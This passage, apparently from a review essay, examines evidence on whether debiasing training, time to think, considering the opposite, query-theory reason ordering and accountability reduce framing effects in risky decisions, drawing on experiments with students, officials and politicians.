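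Together, the games covered six biases that matter in intelligence work, including confirmation bias and anchoring (relying too much on the first figure one sees). Framing was not one of them. Elsewhere in the article, Morewedge and colleagues mention that framing affects physicians as much as patients and can be used to steer shoppers towards lower-fat meat, but they didn't try to train anyone to resist it.

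Besides measuring how biased people's judgements were, the researchers tested whether people could recognise biases in examples and tell them apart. In the first experiment, people who watched the video improved from 35 to 69 out of 100 on this test, and people who played the game improved from 36 to 59. The video was therefore better at teaching people to recognise biases, at least at first, but the game did more to stop them making biased judgements. Someone designing a course on framing who tested only recognition would have chosen the video, the less effective method for reducing bias. The result is also consistent with the previous section's finding that philosophers who knew about framing effects still showed them.

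Short videos can help somewhat, even without practice. Stoycheff, Baruh and Cemalcılar (2026), in *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention*, showed 1,038 teachers and learners scenes that tend to produce biased decisions. A random half then saw an extra segment with information that put the scene in a different light. The segment reduced biased decisions by d = 0.51 among teachers but only 0.11 among learners, and only teachers did better on unrelated tasks afterwards. These results are averages over 21 biases, and the new information gave viewers a good reason to change their minds, which a mere change of wording would not.

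### Does training last, and does it carry over?

Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that retested people at least two weeks after training, or tested them in a realistic situation unlike the training. Only 12 studies, with 17 experiments, met either condition. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, mostly on the same six biases, and only the study by Aczel and colleagues included framing. The benefits of the games often lasted eight to 12 weeks, and in several experiments people who played twice did better than people who played once. No study followed people for longer than 12 weeks. Korteling and colleagues think at least a year is necessary, and conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that such training improves decisions in real life.

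One study now has a follow-up longer than a year. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared a total of 397 students in a critical thinking class and in other philosophy classes at the same university. The teacher introduced each of five rules with an easy case that nearly everyone accepted, such as a young person who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already spent on it. For the rest of the semester, students met harder cases in mixed order and had to recognise which rule applied. Four of the five biases fell by more than d = 0.80, and the benefit remained 16 months later on a new set of questions.

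The students had chosen their own classes, so the two groups may have differed in how much they wanted to reason well. But Bishop and colleagues did check whether the trained students had just become more sceptical of everything, as the managers did in the imaginary course on distrusting good news. Their results are the best reason to think a good course could also produce lasting resistance to framing. None of the five rules was about framing, however, and the training didn't work for the rule about the gambler's fallacy (expecting luck to even out), so the method can't be relied on for every bias.

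Applying a lesson to a new subject is harder than remembering it. Aczel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned in one of two subject areas why large samples are more reliable than small ones. Straight after the lesson they applied the principle equally well in both areas, but two weeks later they did better in the area they had studied. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) summarises another experiment, in which lessons in logic worked only when people both learned the abstract principles and practised on examples. A course on framing that used only medical examples might therefore do little to help someone reading a budget.

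Korteling and colleagues found only one study that tested transfer to a realistic decision. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave graduate students the game about the missing neighbour. Some students played it before working on a business case in one of their ordinary courses, and others played it afterwards. They didn't know that the case and the game were connected. In the case, which was adapted from the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, they had to decide whether a racing team should compete. The story made racing look attractive, but the data on past engine failures indicated that the engine would almost certainly fail (Association for Psychological Science, *Debiasing Your Decisions*).

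Among the 290 students, those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, according to the abstract that Bownds (2019) quotes on his blog. (Korteling and colleagues give 19%, perhaps because they counted percentage points.) Some students worked on the case as long as 52 days after playing the game. This is good evidence that training can improve decisions that aren't labelled as tests, though the students' timetables, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first. But the experiment tested confirmation bias, not framing. The trained students did better because they were more willing to look for evidence against racing, and the case contained that evidence.

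### Noticing a frame when only one version is shown

Textbook problems on framing usually show both descriptions under a heading that indicates what to look for, so the student only has to check that the two are equivalent. Outside the classroom, she reads only that 90% of patients survive. Nothing about that sentence looks wrong, and she has to think of the 10% mortality rate herself.

Some other errors are easier to catch than framing because they are visible in the text. If a colleague argues that a project has already cost too much to abandon, the sunk cost is stated in his argument, and a student from Bishop and colleagues' class could identify it. To catch framing, she would have to think of an alternative description that nobody wrote. And because almost any description has some frame, she can't wait until one looks suspicious to do this.

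Introspection is not a reliable way to detect one's own bias. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* that people can observe their own conclusions but not the associations that produced them, so they tend to think themselves less biased than others. In their experiment with 71 government risk analysts and 118 master's students, how biased participants thought they were was unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed.

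The Argentine questionnaire came close to testing people in this more realistic situation. Each person saw both wordings of the disease problem but only one wording of the attribute-framing question, which asked them to evaluate a drug. After the course, the effect of wording on the drug question fell slightly among students, from d = 0.65 to 0.55, and rose among junior doctors, from 0.71 to 1.03. This makes the students' improvement on the disease problem less reassuring, because they may have improved only because they could compare the wordings. The groups were small and the two problems differ in other ways, so the results don't prove this.

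A fixed habit might work better than general alertness. Korteling and colleagues suspect that debiasing games often teach people a "trick" without changing their underlying way of thinking. For framing, a trick would be enough if people used it without a reminder. For instance, whenever a percentage matters to a decision, the reader could work out the opposite percentage before going on. Some experimenters have similarly trained people to fill in missing outcomes in the disease problem. The habit has limits, since a reader can't turn "200 people will be saved" into a number of deaths without knowing how many are at risk.

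A proper trial of such a habit could use Sellier and colleagues' design. Researchers would teach the habit to a random half of a class. Some weeks later, they would give everyone an ordinary-looking case on a different subject, with half of each group reading about gains and half about losses. If the training worked, the gap between the two wordings would be smaller among the trained students. If the usual gap is 26 points and training halves it, researchers would need about 1,800 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if training removed the effect, they would need about 450, which is nearly three times as many as Aczel and colleagues had.

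## Does thinking harder or considering the opposite help?

Weeks after the course, a trained reader has to remember to consider how else the options could have been described. A prompt printed next to the decision would remind her. Some researchers have told people to think more, by taking their time or explaining their choice. Others have told people to come up with the reasons that the wording leaves out. These instructions are different, though easily confused. A patient who reads that 90% of people survive an operation can think hard about it for ten minutes without considering the 10% who die.

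### Explaining a choice in writing

By 2003, many researchers considered it established that careful thought reduces framing effects. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) tested this on a larger scale than earlier studies. They gave 365 Princeton students a selection from seven problems, each in one wording only. Half the students also had to explain their choices briefly, with no suggestion that anyone would challenge the explanations.

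On the disease problem, 28% of students chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about deaths. The wording changed the answers to all seven problems, and asking students to explain their choices didn't reliably weaken its effect on any of them. On a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, the wording had a clear effect only on the students who explained their choices. That result may well be a fluke, since LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 tests of whether thought changed the effect and only this one was significant. Students who said on the Need for Cognition questionnaire that they enjoy difficult thinking were swayed as easily as the rest.

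A modest benefit on any one problem could have gone undetected, and LeBoeuf and Shafir concede that some of the seven problems change more than the description. One, for example, compares losing a theatre ticket with losing its price in cash. But a remedy that worked well should have had a detectable effect on at least one problem, and the disease and cancer problems change only the description.

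The earlier studies, as LeBoeuf and Shafir describe them, are also less encouraging than their reputation. Miller and Fagley (1991) found framing effects on two problems when they didn't ask participants for a rationale, and on only one when they did. But that one problem showed no effect without a rationale, and several others showed none in either condition. An effect that is statistically significant in one group but not in another may be the same size in both, so these results are weak evidence that asking for a rationale reduces framing effects.

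Kazuhisa Takemura published two studies with opposite results. In the 1994 study, people who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In the 1993 study, 54% of those who justified their choices took the gamble under the gain wording and 81% under the loss wording. Takemura did not count this as framing because the majority preferred the gamble both times. LeBoeuf and Shafir correctly object that framing should be measured by how much the wording shifts choices, whether or not the majority preference changes. The 27-point gap is about what Many Labs found among people who were not asked to justify their choices.

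Sieck and Yates (1997) reduced the framing effect on the disease problem, but only after making people think about it for 50 minutes before choosing, and an 18-point gap between the frames remained. People could also have become bored and half forgotten the problem's wording in that time, so the improvement may not have come from thinking.

Whether people give reasons before or after choosing may matter more than how much they think. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked students which option they preferred and then for the rationale, so a student could choose on impulse and find a reason afterwards. Other experimenters asked for reasons first. Kim, Goldstein and colleagues (2005), in *Framing effects in younger and older adults*, found older adults more susceptible than younger ones under ordinary conditions. According to a later article by Thomas and Millar, writing a rationale before choosing reduced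 the older group's framing effect. Lee and Lee (2009), in *위험결정에서 인지처리수준이 틀 효과에 미치는 영향* (roughly, "The influence of level of processing on framing effects in risky decisions"), told Korean participants to choose on the basis of reasons. These participants showed no framing effect on a problem about saving lives, although a control group did. None of these studies compared reasons written before a choice with reasons written after it, so this explanation is a guess.

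Written explanations do help with some other errors. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, describe their earlier experiment in which people did better on short questions with tempting wrong answers when they explained each answer in a sentence or more. Someone who tries to explain a wrong sum may notice the mistake, but someone who explains why she chose to save 200 people for certain will find no mistake in her explanation, because it is sound. She would have written an equally good explanation for choosing the gamble if the options had described deaths.

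### How much time people need

Very short deadlines make framing effects larger. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, gave 195 Californian students hundreds of choices about imaginary money. A student might start with $78 and choose between a 26% chance of keeping all of it and a sure option, described as either "Keep $20" or "Lose $58". Students had one second to answer in one block of trials and unlimited time in the other.

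*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task with 26 Chinese students and tracked their eye movements. The table shows the share of gambles people chose in each study's first experiment.

| Experiment | Time limit | Average time taken | Gambles, gain wording | Gambles, loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 1 second | 0.6 seconds | 31% | 65% | 34 points |
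| Guo and colleagues | None | 2.1 seconds | 40% | 59% | 19 points |
| Gong and colleagues | 1 second | 0.7 seconds | 11% | 85% | 74 points |
| Gong and colleagues | None | 2.0 to 2.5 seconds | 36% | 49% | 13 points |

With a one-second limit, the students in the eye-tracking study looked at the options fewer times and spent a larger share of their viewing time on the sure option. Without a limit, they looked more at the gamble. This fits the idea that hurried people react to the word "keep" or "lose" without examining the options further.

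In both studies, the wording still influenced people who had no deadline. But these people took only about two seconds per choice, so the experiments compared very quick decisions with slightly slower ones. We can't infer from these results how the wording would affect a manager who spent an afternoon on a report.

The blocks also differed in their instructions and feedback, as well as in time. In the unhurried block, Gong and colleagues told people to consider carefully and maximise their payoff, and showed them their points after every choice. In the hurried block, they told people to be quick and gave feedback only to those who missed the deadline. Guo and colleagues did much the same. People may have resisted the wording better in the unhurried block partly because they had a different goal and could see their results.

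The 74-point gap deserves particular caution. Gong and colleagues also break down the unhurried choices by where the sure option appeared on the screen, and there people facing losses gambled 69% of the time when it was on the left and 57% when it was on the right. Each position came up equally often, so the average should be about 63%, yet the main analysis gives 49%. If the breakdown is correct, the gap without a deadline was closer to 28 points than 13. In a second experiment, with 24 people, the two options appeared half a second apart and time pressure did not significantly enlarge the framing effect (p = 0.10). The larger American study is better evidence, and it found the same pattern when the choices had real consequences.

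The evidence over longer periods is mixed. Guo and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Svenson and Benson in which a 40-second deadline made framing effects smaller, apparently the opposite of their own result. But 40 seconds is about twenty times as long as the students in Guo's study took when they weren't hurried. Framing effects could shrink over the first two seconds, as people take in the second option, and then grow over the next minute, as they think of reasons for the option that the wording favours. No one has measured framing effects over this whole period in one experiment.

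Takemura's *Effect of Decision Time on Framing of Decision* reports that, among 114 people, the framing effect appeared when they had a relatively short time to think but not when they had a long time. If he again looked only at which option the majority preferred, a sizeable difference between the frames could have remained even after long thought. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions to reflect made academics respond more slowly but did not make them detectably harder to sway.

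### What people think about

Some of these conflicts make sense if extra thought strengthens whatever the reader is already thinking about. A reader who is doing sums would then pay more attention to the numbers, while one who is picturing the outcome would picture more vividly what the wording had already suggested.

In *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, Thomas and Millar (2011) directed people's attention to the numbers. In one typical problem, people received $150 and chose between gaining $270 for certain and a 90% chance of gaining $300. In another, they received $450 and chose between losing $30 for certain and a 10% chance of losing $300. In both problems, the sure option left them with $420 and the gamble gave them a 90% chance of ending up with $450.

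In the first experiment, 120 students and 120 people in or around their seventies stopped after every four choices to do another task. Some multiplied sums of money by percentages, using figures from the problems. Others recalled how much money they had started with. In the second experiment, with 272 new participants, half read instructions at the start to "think like a scientist" and use logic, and the other half read instructions to think like a gambler and trust their gut.

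| Task or instruction | Younger: gambles under gains / losses | Gap | Older: gambles under gains / losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the starting amounts | 33% / 43% | 10 points | 32% / 62% | 30 points |
| Multiply amounts by percentages | 45% / 47% | 2 points | 43% / 46% | 3 points |
| Think like a gambler | 43% / 52% | 9 points | 39% / 53% | 14 points |
| Think like a scientist | 45% / 45% | 0 points | 48% / 47% | −1 point |

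These are the best results for any instruction to think, and people weren't choosing at random. If they had tossed a coin for each of the dozen or so choices under one wording, their rates of gambling would have varied around 50% with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Among those who did the multiplication, the standard deviation was 22 to 27 points. Individuals evidently had their own attitudes to risk and kept to them under both wordings.

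Neither experiment had a neutral comparison, though. Thomas and Millar compared doing sums with a memory task that may have tired people or distracted them from the options, and they compared logical thinking with an explicit invitation to be impulsive. The scientists' gap may have been normal for this task and the gamblers' gap inflated. *Eliminating Risk Biases in Elderly Decision-Making*, which appears to describe the same two experiments, reports that the calculation and reasoning conditions helped only the older adults. The younger adults had small gaps to begin with, so there was little to reduce.

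Thoughtful people are more consistent when they see both the gain and loss versions of a problem. In one study by LeBoeuf and Shafir, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. Among those who scored high on the Need for Cognition scale, 79% made the same choice twice, compared with 65% of the low scorers. But the wording swayed both groups equally on the version they saw first. The high scorers were better at noticing that they had seen the problem before, and could then repeat their earlier answer. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that this advantage disappeared when other researchers separated the versions by a week.

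Thinking harder can enlarge framing effects when a problem leaves details for the reader to fill in. In *More Thought* (2004), Igou and Bless ran three experiments with scenarios like the disease problem and found the largest framing effects among people who spent the most time on the decision. The published version, *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007), attributes this to constructive thinking, in which readers add to the information they are given. For example, "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention who they are or what happens to anyone else. A diligent reader fills this in, probably with details that fit a rescue. When the context left less to fill in, extra effort no longer enlarged the effect. Thinking may have helped in Thomas and Millar's experiments because a monetary gamble that states every amount and probability leaves almost nothing to fill in.

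Caring more about the decision seems to work in a similar way. *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect* describes two experiments in which people who felt more involved showed a larger framing effect when the choice was emotional, such as one with lives at stake, and a smaller one when it called for cooler reasoning. So telling readers that a decision is important could make them more susceptible to its wording when the most is at stake.

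### Asking for the missing reasons

Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to produce reasons why one's first answer could be wrong. It goes back to a 1984 article by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, who were studying biased assessment of evidence, not framing. Someone weighing evidence about a policy she supports already knows what the opposite conclusion would be. With framing, the opposite is less clear. Suppose a reader has chosen to save 200 of 600 people for certain. If she asks herself why that might be wrong, she may answer that it gives up the chance of saving everyone. This is a reason to choose the gamble, but she is still thinking about lives saved, and she may never describe her own choice as one in which 400 people die.

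In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, Almashat and colleagues (2008) gave a more specific instruction to young adults choosing between treatments in imaginary medical cases. Before choosing, participants had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. This makes it hard to consider only the survival rate, because listing the disadvantages means mentioning the people who die. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* cites the study as evidence that the framing effect is smaller when people have to deliberate.

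That is promising, but the study had only 102 participants. If they were split equally into four groups, one for each wording with and without the list, each group would have about 25 people. On a single question, the estimate of how much the list narrowed the gap would be uncertain by nearly 40 points in either direction. Several cases per person would narrow this range, but not enough to tell a moderate benefit from a large one. Participants also chose for imaginary patients, and real patients might find it much harder to list the ways they could die.

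Writing a list also takes time, so any benefit could come from slowing down. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group that spent just as long on the case but wrote about something else, such as the plot of the story. The philosophers' experiment gives some reason to think the writing matters, because its instructions to reflect didn't require people to write anything. People who have to fill in a column on a form are less likely to skip an argument than people who only have to think about it.

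### Why the first reasons matter

Query theory explains why a person can think sincerely and at length and still choose the option the wording favours. According to the theory, people often don't have a ready-made preference, so they construct one by asking themselves questions, or queries, and searching their memory for answers. In the disease problem, the questions might be "Why choose the sure programme?" and "Why choose the gamble?"

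People ask these questions one at a time, and the wording influences which they ask first. A reader told that 200 people will be saved is more likely to start with reasons for the sure programme. Suppose she could think of five reasons for each option, and she comes up with four for the sure programme. With those fresh in her mind, she finds it harder to think of reasons for the gamble and comes up with only two, just as someone trying to name ten films keeps coming back to the first few. She weighs four reasons against two and chooses the sure programme. If the options had described deaths, she might have started with the gamble and chosen it by the same honest procedure.

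On this account, telling her to think harder isn't much use, because she will still start with reasons for the sure programme. Asking her first for reasons in favour of the gamble should help more.

Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, pooled results from 27 papers that tested the theory. Wording affected which reasons people produced first (d = 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.41). When experimenters manipulated the order of the reasons, the effect of wording on choice fell from d = 0.92 (0.74 to 1.09) to d = 0.39 (0.25 to 0.53).

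For a choice on which people divide about evenly, this means the gap falls from roughly 39 percentage points to 17. More than half the effect disappears, and no other instruction in this section has produced so large a benefit across so many studies. The remaining gap is still comparable to the 18 points that separated the bankruptcy judges. The starting figure of 0.92 is also well above the 0.60 that Many Labs found on the disease problem, perhaps because the papers include other kinds of choice, such as whether to take money now or wait for a larger amount. Changing the order may therefore not remove more than half of a more typical effect.

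Composto and colleagues find that the order and content of people's reasons account for only part of the effect of wording. Some of the rest may arise, as in prospect theory, because losses feel different from gains before people have thought of any reasons. Some may be a measurement artefact, since a list of typed reasons is a crude record of what someone thought. People may also have started thinking of the reasons the wording favoured before they read the instruction about order.

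The experiments on order are stronger evidence than the lists alone, because people who have already made up their minds may list the reasons for their choice first. But an instruction to begin with reasons for the gamble could hint that the experimenter thinks the gamble is better. And if query theory is right, that instruction should push people towards the gamble even when the description is neutral. The gap may therefore shrink because the instruction offsets the effect of the frame, rather than because people have become harder to influence.

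### When the reader doesn't know which way she has been pushed

To counteract a frame, someone has to know which way it shifts choices. An experimenter who wrote the descriptions knows which reasons to ask for first, but a reader who sees only one description usually doesn't. In one of LeBoeuf and Shafir's problems, students chose between two political candidates whose policies stayed the same across two versions, but each version presented a different candidate as the status quo. Neither version contains an obvious word like "saved" or "die" to alert a reader to the frame. When students saw both versions, 62% chose consistently, compared with 72% on the disease problem.

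A general warning that wording can mislead doesn't solve this, because the reader still has to work out which way the wording has moved her and by how much. If she overestimates the effect, she will overcorrect. Something close to a warning didn't help the philosophers who had to consider other descriptions of the case. A warning would probably be more useful if it prompted a fixed habit, such as working out the opposite percentage.

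Consider-the-opposite seems to avoid the problem, because the reader only needs to know which option she is inclined to choose and can then write the reasons for the other one first. But many people who lean towards the sure programme would prefer it under any wording, and the exercise pushes them away from it too. It even pushes some people in the direction of the frame. Someone who leans towards the gamble despite reading about lives saved has to argue for the sure programme, which the wording already favours.

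Arguing for the other option can look more effective than it is, because switching can narrow the gap between frames even when people are no better at seeing through the wording. Suppose 63% of people lean towards the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 37% when they read about deaths, the usual gap of 26 points. If the exercise makes one person in ten switch, regardless of why they leaned as they did, the figures become about 60% and 40%, and the gap falls to about 21 points. If half of each group switched, the gap would be zero.

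A fairer test would use a problem in which one answer is better than the others, such as Tversky and Kahneman's pair of money decisions. More people should find the better combination if writing the opposite reasons first helps them see past how the options are described. If it only makes them change their minds, some will switch one choice and others both, and few will find the better combination except by luck.

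## Does having to answer for a decision help?

The Princeton students who explained their choices for LeBoeuf and Shafir had no reason to expect anyone to argue with them, unlike a manager who has to defend a plan to a board. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else "accountability." It may lead the manager to think of objections she would otherwise have missed, including that the plan looks good only because of how its author described it. Or it may lead her to look for whatever answer the board will accept.

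The psychologist Philip Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability nearly always affects how people decide, but not always for the better.

### When accountability should improve judgement

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They expect it to help if people don't know what their audience thinks and learn before deciding that they will have to answer for how they reached the decision, not for how it turns out.

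When people learn they must answer for a decision matters, because they defend what they have already done. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock says that people who must answer for something they can't undo spend most of their effort on reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong, which makes them more extreme and rigid. Someone who learns before making up her mind that she will have to explain her decision has nothing to defend yet, so she can put the same effort into looking for weaknesses in her reasoning. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism.

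Someone who knows that her director likes bold plans can recommend the bold one without thinking it through. Tetlock says that some people who adopt their audience's view return to their own once the audience has gone. If she doesn't know what the director wants, she has to prepare for objections from several sides. That preparation could help with framing in particular, because a director she can't predict might ask about the deaths in a plan that mentions only survivors.

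Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe a choice managers often face between judging people's efforts (process accountability) and judging their results (outcome accountability). According to *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), researchers have tended to distrust outcome accountability because they worry that it makes people so anxious about being judged that they can't perform well. People who have to justify bad results may also stick with a failing plan. Simonson and Staw (1992) describe how those who feel most responsible for earlier losses may put even more resources into the same course of action, hoping to turn it around.

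Judging decision-makers on their process rather than their results probably shouldn't be a universal rule. A weather forecaster whose employer checks her results every day soon finds out if her method is poor, but an official who approves one disaster plan in her career learns very little from whether it worked.

Even under the best conditions, an accountable reader can miss a frame. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) quotes Lerner and Tetlock's own acknowledgement that accountability won't reduce a bias if the extra attention doesn't bring any new way of solving the problem to mind. Preparing for objections therefore won't help a reader who never thinks of the other way to describe the choice.

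### Students who expected an interview

Experiments that pay people for their choices often make them less anonymous too, so researchers may attribute to money an effect that comes from accountability. *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability* (Vieider, 2008; published in a journal in 2011) tested the two separately on 166 volunteers at Erasmus University Rotterdam. About half expected an experimenter to interview them about their choices afterwards. The others dropped their questionnaires in a box, knowing that nobody could trace their answers. Within each group, about half had a one-in-five chance of playing one of their choices for real money.

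Every participant saw both versions of a framing problem on the same page. In the gain version, they received €20 and chose between another €5 for certain and a 25% chance of another €20. In the loss version, they received €40 and chose between giving up €15 for certain and a 75% chance of losing €20. In both versions, the sure option left them with €25, and the gamble gave them a 25% chance of ending with €40 and a 75% chance of ending with €20.

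The table shows how many people switched between the two versions, with the usual framing gap in the last column.

| Group | People | Gambled only on the loss | Gambled only on the gain | Inconsistent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, imaginary money | 43 | 18 | 6 | 56% | 28 points |
| Anonymous, real money | 42 | 15 | 7 | 52% | 19 points |
| Interview, imaginary money | 43 | 14 | 3 | 40% | 26 points |
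| Interview, real money | 38 | 6 | 8 | 37% | −5 points |

Overall, 54% of the anonymous students and 38% of the accountable ones contradicted themselves, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Real money made no clear difference to consistency. The accountable students spent almost seven minutes longer on the questionnaire, so they evidently tried harder.

Accountability looks less effective when judged by the framing gap, which was about 24 points among all the anonymous students and 11 among the accountable ones. With samples this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. When the money was imaginary, accountability hardly changed the gap. Fewer accountable students contradicted themselves, but contradictions fell both with and against the framing, so these students may have become more careful in general without becoming much harder to sway.

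Vieider put the two versions on one page to encourage people to compare them, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary documents. A student who expected an interview could see that the interviewer might point out a contradiction between her two answers. She could not have contradicted herself in this way if she had read only one version.

Accountability had a stronger effect on a task with right answers. Students chose six times between two bets for the same prize. In one pair, the first bet paid out if they drew a red chip from a bag that was half red. The second paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the chip each time. The second looks better but wins only about 48% of the time. On average, accountable students picked the worse bet 2.7 times out of six, and anonymous students picked it 3.7 times. Seventeen accountable students never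 picked it, compared with two anonymous ones. People chose slightly worse when real money was at stake.

This fits a pattern Vieider attributes to a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Peter Nye, in which accountability to an unknown audience helped when people knew the correct answer or could work it out with more effort. More effort won't settle whether to save 200 people for certain or take a chance on saving 600.

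The reduction in inconsistency that Vieider found is equivalent to a d of about 0.3. He reports that Takemura's 1993 study found an effect of similar size, and he counts it as evidence that accountability reduces framing effects. But a 27-point gap remained among the participants in that study who justified their choices, so accountability at best weakened a large effect.

### Politicians who thought about voters

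Reminding elected politicians that they answer to voters made them take more risks, but only if they wanted to run again. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a modified version of the disease problem to 440 serving local politicians from across the United States. They drew some politicians' attention to the public nature of the decision and its possible electoral consequences. Describing the options as gains or losses changed the politicians' choices, as it does other people's.

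Thinking about voters can make politicians more willing to gamble without making them more resistant to framing. Suppose 40% of politicians would gamble when they read about lives saved and 65% when they read about deaths. If thinking about voters raises both figures by 10 points, the gap is still 25 points. The shift goes in the direction the wording favours for politicians who read about deaths, and against it for those who read about lives saved.

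One possible explanation for the result is that politicians worry about how they would justify the decision to voters. A politician who chooses the sure programme has to say that she accepted 400 deaths. If she gambles and loses, she can say that she tried to save everyone. This would also explain why the reminder had no such effect on politicians who were not planning to run again.

The reminder also met few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. It came before the decision, but politicians usually have some idea of what their voters want, and voters are more likely to judge them on how many people died than on how they weighed the options. The Rotterdam students knew only that someone would ask them about their choices.

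### The easiest option to defend

Vieider, drawing on a 1989 article by Simonson, explains that when a problem has no obvious solution, people tend to pick the option they can justify most easily. In such cases, accountability can make decisions worse. For example, it strengthens the compromise effect, the tendency to choose the middle of three options, perhaps because a moderate choice is easy to defend. It also makes people more reluctant to bet when they don't know the odds.

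Each wording of the disease problem makes a different choice easy to defend. Someone who has read about lives saved can say, "I made sure that 200 people lived," while someone who has read about deaths can say, "I refused to let 400 people die." Both statements sound responsible, and an audience that has read the same document will probably accept either. An accountable person who looks for the easiest defence could therefore be more influenced by the wording than someone who decides in private.

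Vieider's students didn't behave this way, but they could see both descriptions, so neither defence was obviously easier. The danger should be greater when the decision-maker and her audience have seen only one description.

### A reviewer and a risky programme

A hypothetical health official has to review an emergency plan for 600 people. According to the plan, 400 people will die under Programme A. Under Programme B, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will. The plan's author recommends B, and the official will have to justify her decision to a board.

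Suppose the board will judge her by the resulting number of deaths, the measure used in the proposal. If she chooses A, 400 people die and she is certain to face criticism. If she chooses B, she has a one-in-three chance of escaping it. Unless the criticism for 600 deaths would be much harsher than for 400, B is the safer choice for her career.

Suppose instead that the proposal had described survivors, so that the board regards 200 people rescued as a success. A guarantees that success, while B carries a two-in-three chance that she will have to explain why she gave up the certain rescue of 200 people. The programmes and her wish to avoid blame are the same, but her safer choice is now A. This holds even if she recognises how the wording affects the choice, as long as she believes the board doesn't.

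The board can also learn very little about her judgement from the result, because B fails two times out of three however carefully she chose it. If it fails, she has a strong motive to insist that she was right, and perhaps to support a similar gamble next time.

Under process accountability, the board tells her in advance that it will examine how she decided and disregard the result. She doesn't know which programme its members prefer. She no longer needs B to succeed, but she must be ready for questions, so she works out that A saves 200 people and B saves 200 on average. "A would let 400 people die" is now a weak argument for B, because on average B would too. To approve B, she needs a reason for taking the risk itself, such as that the community could not survive the loss of two-thirds of its members. This reason is equally good whether the proposal is worded in terms of survivors or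 deaths.

But the board could also make its review too easy to pass. If it requires only a written rationale, she can comply by writing that she was unwilling to accept 400 certain deaths, without mentioning the survivors.

### What the process has to include

Chen and Libgober tested two requirements for American regulators, to give reasons and to analyse costs and benefits. In their experiment, 1,975 American adults each answered one wording of the disease problem. Before choosing, some explained their views in a few sentences, some compared the programmes by multiplying and adding, and some did the calculations and then wrote an explanation. Nobody had to follow the results.

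| Requirement before choosing | Framing gap |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8 points |
| Explanation | 30.5 points |
| Calculations | 24.8 points |
| Calculations, then explanation | 12.9 points |

Writing an explanation did not by itself reduce the gap between frames, even though people wrote it before they chose. Doing calculations alone reduced the gap very little. Doing both cut it by about half, perhaps because people who had just worked through the numbers could write about those instead of the wording. The evidence that the two work better in combination is only borderline (t = −1.86), so the experiment is worth repeating before anyone builds a procedure around it.

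Correct arithmetic may not be essential. The framing effect shrank at least as much among participants whose calculations were inconsistent as among those whose calculations made sense, though Chen and Libgober warn that these groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Doing the calculations may have changed how people thought about the consequences, even when they got the sums wrong.

The participants completed an online survey and didn't have to defend anything to a board, so the experiment is better evidence of what a board should require than of the effect of having one. A reviewer who expected questions might do the calculations more carefully, or she might adjust them until they supported the answer she thought the board wanted.

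### From students to officials

Professionals may respond to accountability differently from students. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) also lists studies that link accountability to flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

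This doesn't necessarily mean that professionals think differently. Chen and Libgober cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer of hundreds of paired experiments on elites and ordinary people. Only 12% of the pairs differed in the size of the effect, and only 2% in its direction. *In a League of Their Own* describes the findings on politicians as conflicting. Small samples of elites can also hide real differences, and Sheffer (2019) points out in *Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias* that tests of accountability on serving politicians are scarce.

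The larger difference is probably the situation. A student in Rotterdam only had to explain some choices about small sums of money to an experimenter. An official often knows what her minister wants, has supported similar plans before, and expects people to judge her by the result. These are almost the opposite of the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock expect accountability to help. An organisation could bring its reviews closer to those conditions by telling reviewers before they read a plan that they will be questioned, and by choosing questioners whose views the reviewers don't know. But questioners who have read only the author's description of the plan may find nothing wrong with a decision that simply follows it.

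## Do group discussion and opposing arguments help?

A board that questions a reviewer usually has to make its own decision too. If it decides by majority vote, the vote can enlarge a framing effect even when every member reasons as well as she would alone, so five people won't necessarily notice what one missed.

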